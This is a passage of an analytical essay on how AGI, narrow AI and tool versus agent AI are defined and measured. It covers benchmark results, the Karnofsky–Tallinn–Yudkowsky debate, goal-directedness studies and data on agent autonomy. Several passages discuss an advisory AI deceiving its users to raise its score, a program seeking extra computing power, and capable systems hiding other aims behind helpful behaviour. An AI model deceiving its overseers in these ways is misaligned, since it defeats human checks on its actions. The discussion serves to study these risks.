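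Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. In his formal model, the intelligent system writes a "skill program" to do the task, sees how the program's responses score, updates itself and writes a better one. When training ends, the examiner freezes the last skill program and tests it on new situations. Chollet treated skill as a property of the frozen program and intelligence as a property of the system that wrote it, so he attributed the intelligence behind a hand-written program to the engineer.

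He also ranked systems by breadth without counting tasks, according to how far they can go beyond what they and their developers have met before. A program that has worked through every possible game of noughts and crosses does not go beyond it at all. An image classifier can handle new photographs of cats and dogs. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would adapt to surprises across a whole area of life, and human beings can take on tasks unlike any that they or their ancestors faced.

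*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet himself offered his definition only as a useful one. Examples support both views. A person who can no longer form new memories keeps a wide range of skills, and it would be odd to call that person narrow. A baby can do hardly anything, yet it is the standard example of a general learner. It seems better to measure separately how many tasks a system has mastered and how fast it learns, and to say which one a claim about "general" AI refers to.

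### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

The most detailed attempt to measure breadth is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results to see which abilities vary together. The paper adapts the theory into ten broad abilities and gives each a tenth of the total marks.

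| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
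| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and writing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total (per cent) | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, an uneven profile that the researchers called "jagged". They judged the AI systems of 2025 to be narrower than well-educated people overall, though far better at some tasks. They warned that developers can hide a weakness by using a strength to make up for it. For example, a model that cannot remember last week's work can reread a transcript of it every time. The researchers thought this gives an illusion of breadth, because rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working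 once there are weeks of material.

Psychologists settled the broad structure of the list before anyone used it to judge AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore cannot pass by excelling at a favourable subset of the abilities. But the paper also notes that the list measures coverage of the ten areas and not transfer to new conditions, which is closer to what Chollet had in mind. The contrast is only partial, because the marks for memory storage and for working out hidden rules do reward learning. The list also leaves out autonomy, so a system could get full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues without ever acting unless asked. OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

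The choice of abilities and weights affects the result as much as the choice of tasks did for the Go program. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities that an earlier version of the psychological theory includes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and does the opposite, giving sensing and movement half the weight:

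$$G = 0.5 \times (\text{average cognitive score}) + 0.5 \times (\text{sensorimotor score})$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1. A program with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 0.5, although it might well get 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. The right figure depends on whether one wants to measure thinking or everything people do. Gubrud's examples included running a mine, so he would have had some reason to count physical abilities.

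Another problem with adding up the scores, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that strengths can hide gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. If one instead multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero, because one of its scores is zero.

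The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original table. These totals therefore describe models from 2023 and 2025. Newer models have to be assessed with separate tests.

### Results from 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a test descended from one that Chollet published in 2019, comes close to measuring the speed of learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. A system that succeeds only by trying everything therefore gets a low score.

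In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model with the adapter used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. The two scores can also be read as belonging to two different systems. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), considers both scores genuine, taking the lower as closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher as that of a complete, specially tuned system. Human players remember their own reasoning between moves, so a model that loses its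 reasoning is at a disadvantage that no person faces. Either way, Chollet compared neural networks in 2019 to the program with stored moves, and the result is strong evidence against applying that view to the models of 2026. It does not settle whether such a model can learn something and still know it days later, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

Astra's scores on other tests were uneven. 吴 reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The model scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. 吴 concludes that it matches or beats people where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails in long, vague procedures. The pattern is plausible, but a fair comparison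 between tests would need human scores on each, because 41 per cent would be impressive on a test that most office workers fail.

After the release, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree over a chosen range of tasks, so on his view a bare yes or no would mean little. Gubrud's definition covers nearly every operation that needs a human mind, including running a factory, so a system that still often fails at long office procedures does not meet it.

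## Tools and agents: whether a system pursues goals

Under Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, a chess program is a tool if it displays its best move and an agent if it plays the move. He developed the distinction in 2011 in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and valued the Singularity Institute's work. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Karnofsky with introducing the idea of tool AI.

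The institute expected a superintelligent machine to reshape the world in pursuit of whatever goal its programmers gave it, so even a small mistake in the goal could be fatal. In a telephone call with Tallinn in May 2011, Karnofsky asked why the machine should act at all (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He suggested that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its programmers can make it only report the results.

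### Two sets of instructions

Karnofsky gave the distinction its best-known form in May 2012, in a post explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He described tools and agents by the instructions each would follow.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | Work out which action A would maximise parameter P, given data D | Work out which action A would maximise parameter P, given data D |
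| Then | Summarise the calculation for a user, including A, its likely effects along the way and other actions that score well | Execute A |

P can be any quantity, such as the speed of a journey, and D is the information the program already has.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can change the settings to get a different route, or print the route or send it to a phone. The program has no goal that depends on the driver following the route, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky granted that a mathematician could describe its behaviour with a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are), since any behaviour can be described that way, but he held that no such function drives the program.

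Karnofsky's argument depends on the claim that calculation can be separated from execution. Wherever programmers can make the calculation a distinct step, he argued, they can have the software report the result instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool and expected the same of AGI. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself works by listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

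In 2011 Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each action on a list, scores the outcome by what the user asked for, and reports the action with the best score. He thought that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time. He imagined that programmers would build that step by working out how people predict things and running the same method on faster hardware.

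### Tools and oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In 2011 Karnofsky called his tool proposal a form of oracle, but by 2012 he had decided that the institute used the word for agents. In some of its discussions, an oracle was a hostile agent that people kept in a box and tried to control. In others, it was an agent carefully designed to have the goal of answering helpfully, and he thought designing one would be about as hard as giving a more active machine a safe goal.

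An oracle answers questions because doing so serves some goal it has. Karnofsky's tool has no goal, so people don't need to confine it or give it the right goal. He called it a "category error" to say that such a program wants something. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

A tool and an oracle might give the same good answer, so a user could not tell them apart from that answer alone. They differ in how they select it. Tallinn had already doubted that this distinction was easy to make. He pointed out that a question-answering program may have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answers are true, and that most AI programs contain parts that maximise something.

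### Tallinn's master program

Tallinn's simplest objection was that very little is needed to turn a tool into an agent. He imagined someone connecting the tool to a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries the tool for the packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The tool still only reports, but the two programs together form an agent with a catastrophic goal. Someone could set this up through malice or carelessness.

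Karnofsky replied that it was "probably though not definitely" trivial to turn his machine into an agent in this way. He doubted a program limited to sending data could do as much as a healthy person with plenty of money. He also thought few people would try, since connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But he still saw a risk in his machine because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about somebody using it to take over the world than about a master program.

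The claim that calculating and executing are separable supports Tallinn's argument as well as Karnofsky's, because if programmers can replace the step that acts with a step that reports, someone else can swap them back. Whether a tool remains a tool then depends on everyone who has access to it. Tallinn expected competing groups to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for people, and to ask the machines for improvements to the machines' own code. Karnofsky thought that owners would rather ask for weapons or medicines, and would be afraid to let the machine act on its own. He concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed mostly about how people behave and how to handle uncertainty, and only a little about programming. Tallinn thought there was a less than 10 per cent chance that the first AGI would be a harmless tool and that nobody would use it to build anything worse.

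Tallinn also worried about the prediction step, which he compared to a rug with all the problems swept under it. He asked what would prevent harm if a powerful program, given an extremely hard mathematical question, looked for more computing power to answer it. Karnofsky answered that a program comparing several actions must be able to predict their results without performing them, as people do when they plan. In 2012 he added that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if it needs more, can tell its users what to collect and why.

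This addresses the danger that the program tries out its plans, but it answers Tallinn's hard question only if the prediction is a fixed calculation, which takes longer on a hard problem. A program that also decides how to calculate, for example by choosing which computers to use, is already selecting actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued in an earlier essay that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found the passage vague because it did not explain why the powerful calculation could not end in a report, as it does in ordinary software.

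He gave a similar answer to people who thought an AI would have to rewrite its own code to become very intelligent, and would turn into an agent in the process. Developers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, which would leave them with a better tool.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He left open whether a tool might be the best kind of AI to build, but denied that choosing one would let designers avoid the hard problems. He counted four "magical" parts in the Google Maps AGI, meaning parts whose workings nobody had described: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good plans without checking every possibility, and a function that explains the plan to the user.

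Real planners take short cuts, and Yudkowsky noted that even Google Maps does not check every route. He also noted that Rubik's Cube is hard to solve although anyone can work out what a given sequence of moves will do. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new methods. Yudkowsky inferred that a machine able to out-plan humanity would need to do original research and write its own code, rather than just run the human method of prediction on faster hardware.

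Explaining a plan may be as hard as finding it. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Users of a tool that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer may be unable to check whether the resulting protein would work. Designers could tell the program to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing what to display based on its effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The forecast was accurate, and it led to the end of the disease at no cost. If the designers score reports by how good their results are instead of by their accuracy, the program may report a falsehood because believing it leads to a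 good result.

Karnofsky responded in the comments with a test case based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's exact mathematical description of an ideal agent. He proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, display it by a fixed method with no goal of its own, answer questions about it, and contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. He thought this kind of experimenting was safer than proving a design safe before running it.

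Yudkowsky replied that AIXI only predicts its own future inputs, by combining a huge number of possible programs. Nothing in its calculations corresponds in any obvious way to people or houses, so a simple display routine would have nothing to translate. He also thought it was hard to say which effects a report should mention. For example, one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection. A program without the information that people value music might leave this out, and one that listed every consequence would never finish.

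Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but pointed out that developers had often solved them in practice. He couldn't understand Google Maps's raw calculations, but the map on the screen showed him what the program predicted and why. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was misleading because Google Maps is much simpler than a mind. He said the winning entry in a competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations, which blended 107 algorithms, would be much harder to explain. Language models have since given some support to both views, because they describe plans in fluent everyday language, but their descriptions don't reliably reflect the calculations behind them.

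### A report as an action

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, argued that having a person read the plans removes less of the danger than it seems to. Suppose a plan involves killing people one at a time. An agent could start on its own, but people following a tool's advice would notice the first deaths and stop. A tool that predicted this failure would not recommend the plan. It would instead recommend plans that people will not want to stop, or cannot stop once begun, whether or not the plans are good for them. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent.

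His argument assumes that the program takes the reader's reaction into account. A commenter on his post pointed out that it need not, and an example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. A city council asks a program for the strongest possible bridge. Design X would score 90 if built, and design Y would score 70. Because X is ugly, the council has only a 20 per cent chance of accepting it, but it is certain to accept Y. An unbuilt bridge scores nothing.

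A program that scores each design as if somebody will build it reports X. A program that scores each report it could make by the likely result gets 0.2 × 90 = 18 for recommending X and 70 for recommending Y, so it recommends Y. It could get 90 by describing X so misleadingly that the council is certain to accept it. Both programs only give advice, but the second can raise its score by deceiving the council.

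Karnofsky's 2011 code is the harmless kind because it finishes scoring the actions before it reports anything and never scores the report. His instruction to find the action that "would maximize parameter P" is less clear, because displaying a plan is also an action. Yudkowsky's point about explanations is relevant too, because designers who reward a program for reports that people understand and approve of make the reader's reaction part of the score again.

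### Three criteria in one distinction

Karnofsky makes three claims about a tool. A person decides what to do with its output, it does not try to bring about any outcome, and it has no wants of its own. All three are plausible for Google Maps, so it doesn't matter which of them makes it a tool. In other cases, some of the claims are true and others are false.

| System | Does a person stand between its output and the effect? | Does it select its outputs to bring about an outcome? | Does it have wants of its own? |
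|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Yes | No | No |
| A garden sprinkler on a timer | No | No | No |
| A self-driving car | No | Yes | No |
| A video site's recommendation program, built to maximise viewing time | Yes | Yes | No |
| An oracle imagined as an agent in a box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The recommendation program only suggests videos, and nothing plays until a viewer chooses one, so it is a tool if what matters is that a person decides. But it selects suggestions according to how long they are likely to keep people watching, and would suggest different videos if its estimates changed, so it is an agent if what matters is that a system chooses its outputs to reach a target. It has no wants in any ordinary sense, since the company chose viewing time as the target and can replace it at any time.

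The sprinkler shows the opposite mismatch. It waters the garden without needing anyone's approval, but it pursues no goal, because it does not estimate what the water will achieve and keeps running even in the rain.

The "no" entries for wants are the most open to dispute. If wants are mental states, whether a machine can have any is part of Searle's question about minds. In a weaker sense, a system has wants of its own if it keeps pursuing a goal that its present users did not set and might object to. A program could do this without any feelings. Tallinn's worry about implicit goals is about wants in this weaker sense.

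The criteria also support different parts of Karnofsky's case for safety. His claim that users can discard a bad plan depends only on a person deciding whether to carry it out. His claim that a tool has no reason to deceive also depends on the program not choosing its reports according to what people will do in response. Viewers can ignore the videos a program recommends, but they can't be sure it chose them for their benefit.

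People who act on an AI's suggestions also check them to varying degrees. A council that understands why a bridge will stand is making a decision, but a patient who takes a drug because a program printed its formula checks almost nothing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had made little progress in working out precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

### Measuring goal pursuit

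Success at a task is a poor measure of how far a system pursues the goal, because a weak system may do its best and fail while a strong one succeeds without much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what language models achieved with what they could have achieved. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and scored it as follows:

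$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best possible tower is 17.5 centimetres. With its imperfect ability to measure blocks, the model could reach 17, but it reaches 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A tower of 17 centimetres would have scored 1, even though a taller one was possible.

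The experiments had four main tasks, set in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about a tenth of the height, so measuring several times helped.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
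| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and state how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Make the same division and build the towers, despite disturbances |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers, despite disturbances |

To test persistence, the simulation had a 20 per cent chance at each step of swapping the model's action for a random one, and a 20 per cent chance of inserting a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

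To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested its skills one at a time. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size but always used its estimates in the best way. Any gap between the simulated builder's towers and the model's showed ability that the model had but did not use.

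Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on information gathering or on the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was low.

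The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. The researchers also added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, but even with encouragement it did not use its full ability.

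A high score does not make a system an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Several models were fully goal-directed in the cognitive effort task, although they only stated an answer, as a tool does. The score also doesn't show whether a model has wants of its own, because the researchers measured only its pursuit of the goal in the instructions. They suggested that a model may have stopped measuring early because its training had rewarded short answers and quick work. If so, a low score for one goal may come from pursuing another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of the opposite error, that a capable system with other aims may look helpful because helping serves those aims, and describes good behaviour alone as an increasingly weak sign that a system has the right goals.

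Everitt and colleagues also limited their experiments to tasks with blocks, and left out models that reason at length before answering because these kept making up the simulation's replies. The models they tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more out of date than the method.

### Measuring autonomy

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agency, the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, from autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. An agent with little autonomy stops often for approval, but it can still pursue a goal persistently, even if someone approves every step.

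Researchers do not always distinguish autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for instance, defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of task it completes reliably. This measure is useful for deciding how much to delegate, but it could rate an agent as highly autonomous even if the agent asks permission at every step.

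Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks instead at what people let agents do. It defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. A "tool" here is software that the model can operate, such as a program for sending messages. This meaning is unrelated to Karnofsky's. The model repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action. The software that runs this loop does much the same job as Tallinn's master program.

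Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Among the longest one in a thousand turns, the time nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious.

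Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each action beforehand. The approval setting resembles the choice Karnofsky described, since the same model either proposes an action or carries it out. This kind of autonomy depends on how people use a model as much as on the model itself.

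Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It had Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. About 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest (87 per cent).

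Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who work with agents and also found that people supervised the agents closely. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports their finding that 68 per cent of the agents in regular use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers set these limits deliberately because they did not trust the agents to be reliable for longer.

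Anthropic's figures cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering. Claude produced the ratings, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the records by hand. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. It also could not see what customers did with the output, so some agents that seemed to act alone may have had a person reviewing their work before it took effect.

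## How the three pairs came to share one vocabulary

Searle, Kurzweil and Karnofsky each introduced a pair of terms to make a different, largely unrelated point. Yet someone who looks up "weak AI" today will often find a definition of narrow AI, and several well-known definitions of general AI require it to be conscious or to act without supervision. The pairs merged without anyone planning it. Some of the words already had other uses in AI research, and Kurzweil then contrasted a word from one pair with a word from another. Reference works and companies based their definitions on this mixed vocabulary.

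### Words with earlier uses

When Searle called the computer of weak AI a "tool", he meant an instrument that psychologists use. A program can serve that purpose whether or not it pursues a goal. Suppose a psychologist writes a program that steers a simulated rat through a maze, to test a theory of how real rats learn. The program is a tool in Searle's sense because it helps to test the theory, and an agent in Karnofsky's sense because it chooses each turn and takes it. A reader who confuses Searle's sense of "tool" with Karnofsky's could conclude that weak AI never acts on its own, which does not follow from anything Searle wrote.

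Goertzel (2007) used "tool" in another way. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a poor name because "an artifice is a tool" and AIs "may not want to be our tools". A tool in this sense is something that exists to serve its owner, so a self-driving car is a tool, although it is an agent by Karnofsky's test.

"Weak" had a technical meaning in AI research about ten years before Searle's paper. Early researchers hoped to write programs that could solve any kind of problem by searching through possible steps. In a 1969 paper on ill-structured problems, Allen Newell called such general procedures weak methods. One of them, "generate and test", produces candidate answers one after another and checks each. Because it requires only a way to produce candidates and a way to recognise a right answer, it applies to an enormous range of problems but offers little help with any of them. Newell thought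 that more general methods tend to be less powerful because they assume less about a problem and so have less to work with.

Russell and Norvig explain the term in the same way in the first chapter of their textbook. Their example is DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers began in the 1960s to work out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and the masses of the fragments into which a laboratory instrument had broken it. The simplest version generated every structure the formula allowed, predicted the fragments of each, and compared them with the measurements. Even molecules of moderate size had far too many possible structures to try. The researchers consulted chemists, who look for patterns of fragments that indicate a familiar group of atoms, and wrote rules of this kind into the program. Once the program had identified a group, it could ignore most of the candidates. Russell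 and Norvig describe such knowledge as suited to "narrow areas of expertise".

In this vocabulary, general methods are weak, and programs become powerful by becoming narrow. Present usage is almost the reverse, since most people who write "weak AI" now mean narrow AI. Newell's observation is still compatible with language models, which are both general and good at many things, because their developers trained them on specific knowledge of many fields. Early researchers hoped that one method would work without such knowledge.

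Researchers also applied "weak" and "strong" to agents. People were calling all sorts of programs agents, and in *Intelligent Agents* (1995) the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to clarify the term by defining a weak and a strong sense. An agent in the weak sense works without direct human intervention, interacts with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. An agent in the strong sense does all this, and its designers also describe or build it using concepts that normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

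A program that plans deliveries and negotiates with other programs for loading slots is a weak agent. If its designer stores its traffic information under the heading "beliefs" and the deliveries it has committed to under "intentions", it becomes a strong agent. These headings are not evidence that the program has a mind, and Searle could accept the whole description without conceding anything about strong AI. Even the weak agent chooses actions and carries them out, so by Karnofsky's test it is fully an agent, not a tool.

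### Kurzweil's mixed pair

Kurzweil opposed "strong" AI to "narrow" AI, while other writing opposed it to "weak" AI. This encouraged the mistaken inference that "weak" and "narrow" mean the same thing. A word with two senses can have two unrelated opposites, as "light" is the opposite of both "dark" and "heavy". "Weak" is the opposite of "strong" when the subject is minds, and "narrow" is its opposite only when "strong" refers to breadth, as it does in Kurzweil's usage.

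Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the alternatives.

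Goertzel had two objections to calling such systems strong AI, as Kurzweil did. The term implied that existing systems were "weak", which he thought needlessly insulted the people who built them, and this was also inaccurate, since Deep Blue is "a rather strong chess player". Here "strong" refers to capability, which is another sense of the word. The objection is fair as a point about how the terms sound, but it doesn't apply to Searle's usage, in which "weak" described a claim and did not criticize any program. Kurzweil avoided the insult by using "narrow" instead of "weak", but Goertzel and Pennachin found the mismatched pair of "strong" and "narrow" unsatisfactory.

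Goertzel's other objection, a correct one, was that "strong AI" already had a specific meaning in philosophy. He described that meaning as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, "we should assume it actually has a mind". This is not quite what Searle wrote. Searle's strong AI is the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Goertzel's version is a rule for inferring a mind from behaviour, and a person can accept either without the other.

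Ned Block, one of the critics who discussed Searle's memorised program, had an example that separates Goertzel's rule from Searle's strong AI. He imagined a machine that stores sensible replies for every conversation that could take place within an hour and merely looks up the next one. By Goertzel's rule we should assume that it has a mind, because it behaves like someone who does. A supporter of Searle's strong AI can deny this, since looking up replies is the wrong program. Someone else might accept Goertzel's rule but doubt that a program alone produces a mind, perhaps because they think only machines with the right physical make-up will ever behave so well. Goertzel's version of strong AI is closer to the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which is also a claim about machines that act intelligently.

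Goertzel also had doubts about his own term. He thought "general" was problematic because no real system can solve every kind of problem equally well, and he noted that Legg had helped to collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence. He liked that the term recalls the "g factor", the quantity that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But psychologists introduced g to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It is a pattern among many people's scores, and a higher g means better performance, not a wider range of tasks. The mediocre generalist that gets 30 marks on every task is broad, but a person with those scores would have a low g. The association with g therefore made it easier to confuse breadth with capability, although Goertzel had published a formal definition that separated generality from the degree of intelligence.

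### What the first AGI book added to breadth

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* is dated 2007, although Goertzel remembers it as 2005. The book loosely defines AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were built.

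Only the later part of this concerns breadth, and it covers both mastered tasks and the ability to learn new ones. "Autonomous self-control" concerns how the system acts, and might mean that it works without supervision or that it pursues its own goals. "Self-understanding" is harder to classify. A program that can estimate how often its answers are wrong understands itself in a practical sense, without necessarily experiencing anything. But a reader who knows that strong AI is about minds will easily take the term to mean self-consciousness.

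The wording of Goertzel's 2007 article in a journal of the Terasem movement, which is interested in future forms of consciousness, makes that reading natural. The article described narrow AI, a term Goertzel thought he had picked up from one of Kurzweil's books, as a system that is highly intelligent in a single domain. His examples were Deep Blue and the car with which Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford had won a race for driverless vehicles. He said such programs lack "reflective awareness" and any understanding of context. An AGI, by contrast, could enter a new context and work out how to achieve its goals there "autonomously and proactively". It could learn a game from examples without being told the rules, or go to a new country and learn the language and customs.

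His example of the car does not fit the contrast very well. The car drove itself over a long desert course, choosing its speed and path, so it was already autonomous and already pursued a goal, but it could do nothing except drive. If an AGI differs from the car in acting autonomously, the difference must lie in the range of situations it can deal with. Goertzel's examples of learning games and languages fit that interpretation, which leaves breadth as the only real difference between narrow and general AI.

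The article also has a third category, programs with unlimited computing power, which later accounts mostly drop. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had shown mathematically that such programs could have any degree of general intelligence. Goertzel thought this work philosophically important but not much use to engineers, because the programs need more computing power than the physical universe contains. AGI in his sense falls between these programs and Deep Blue. So "general" at first meant something rather modest, "intelligence that solves more than one problem", and Goertzel admitted that the definition was fuzzy.

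When a definition combines several properties, everything that meets it has all of them by definition. If a magazine defines a "master chef" as someone who cooks superbly and owns a restaurant, then every master chef owns a restaurant, but it does not follow that a talented cook who keeps practicing will come to own one. Similarly, every AGI is autonomous under the 2007 definition, because a system without autonomy does not qualify however many things it can do. It does not follow that a system will become autonomous as it becomes broader. Showing that would require evidence about how such systems are built and used.

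### Encyclopaedias, an expert group and a company

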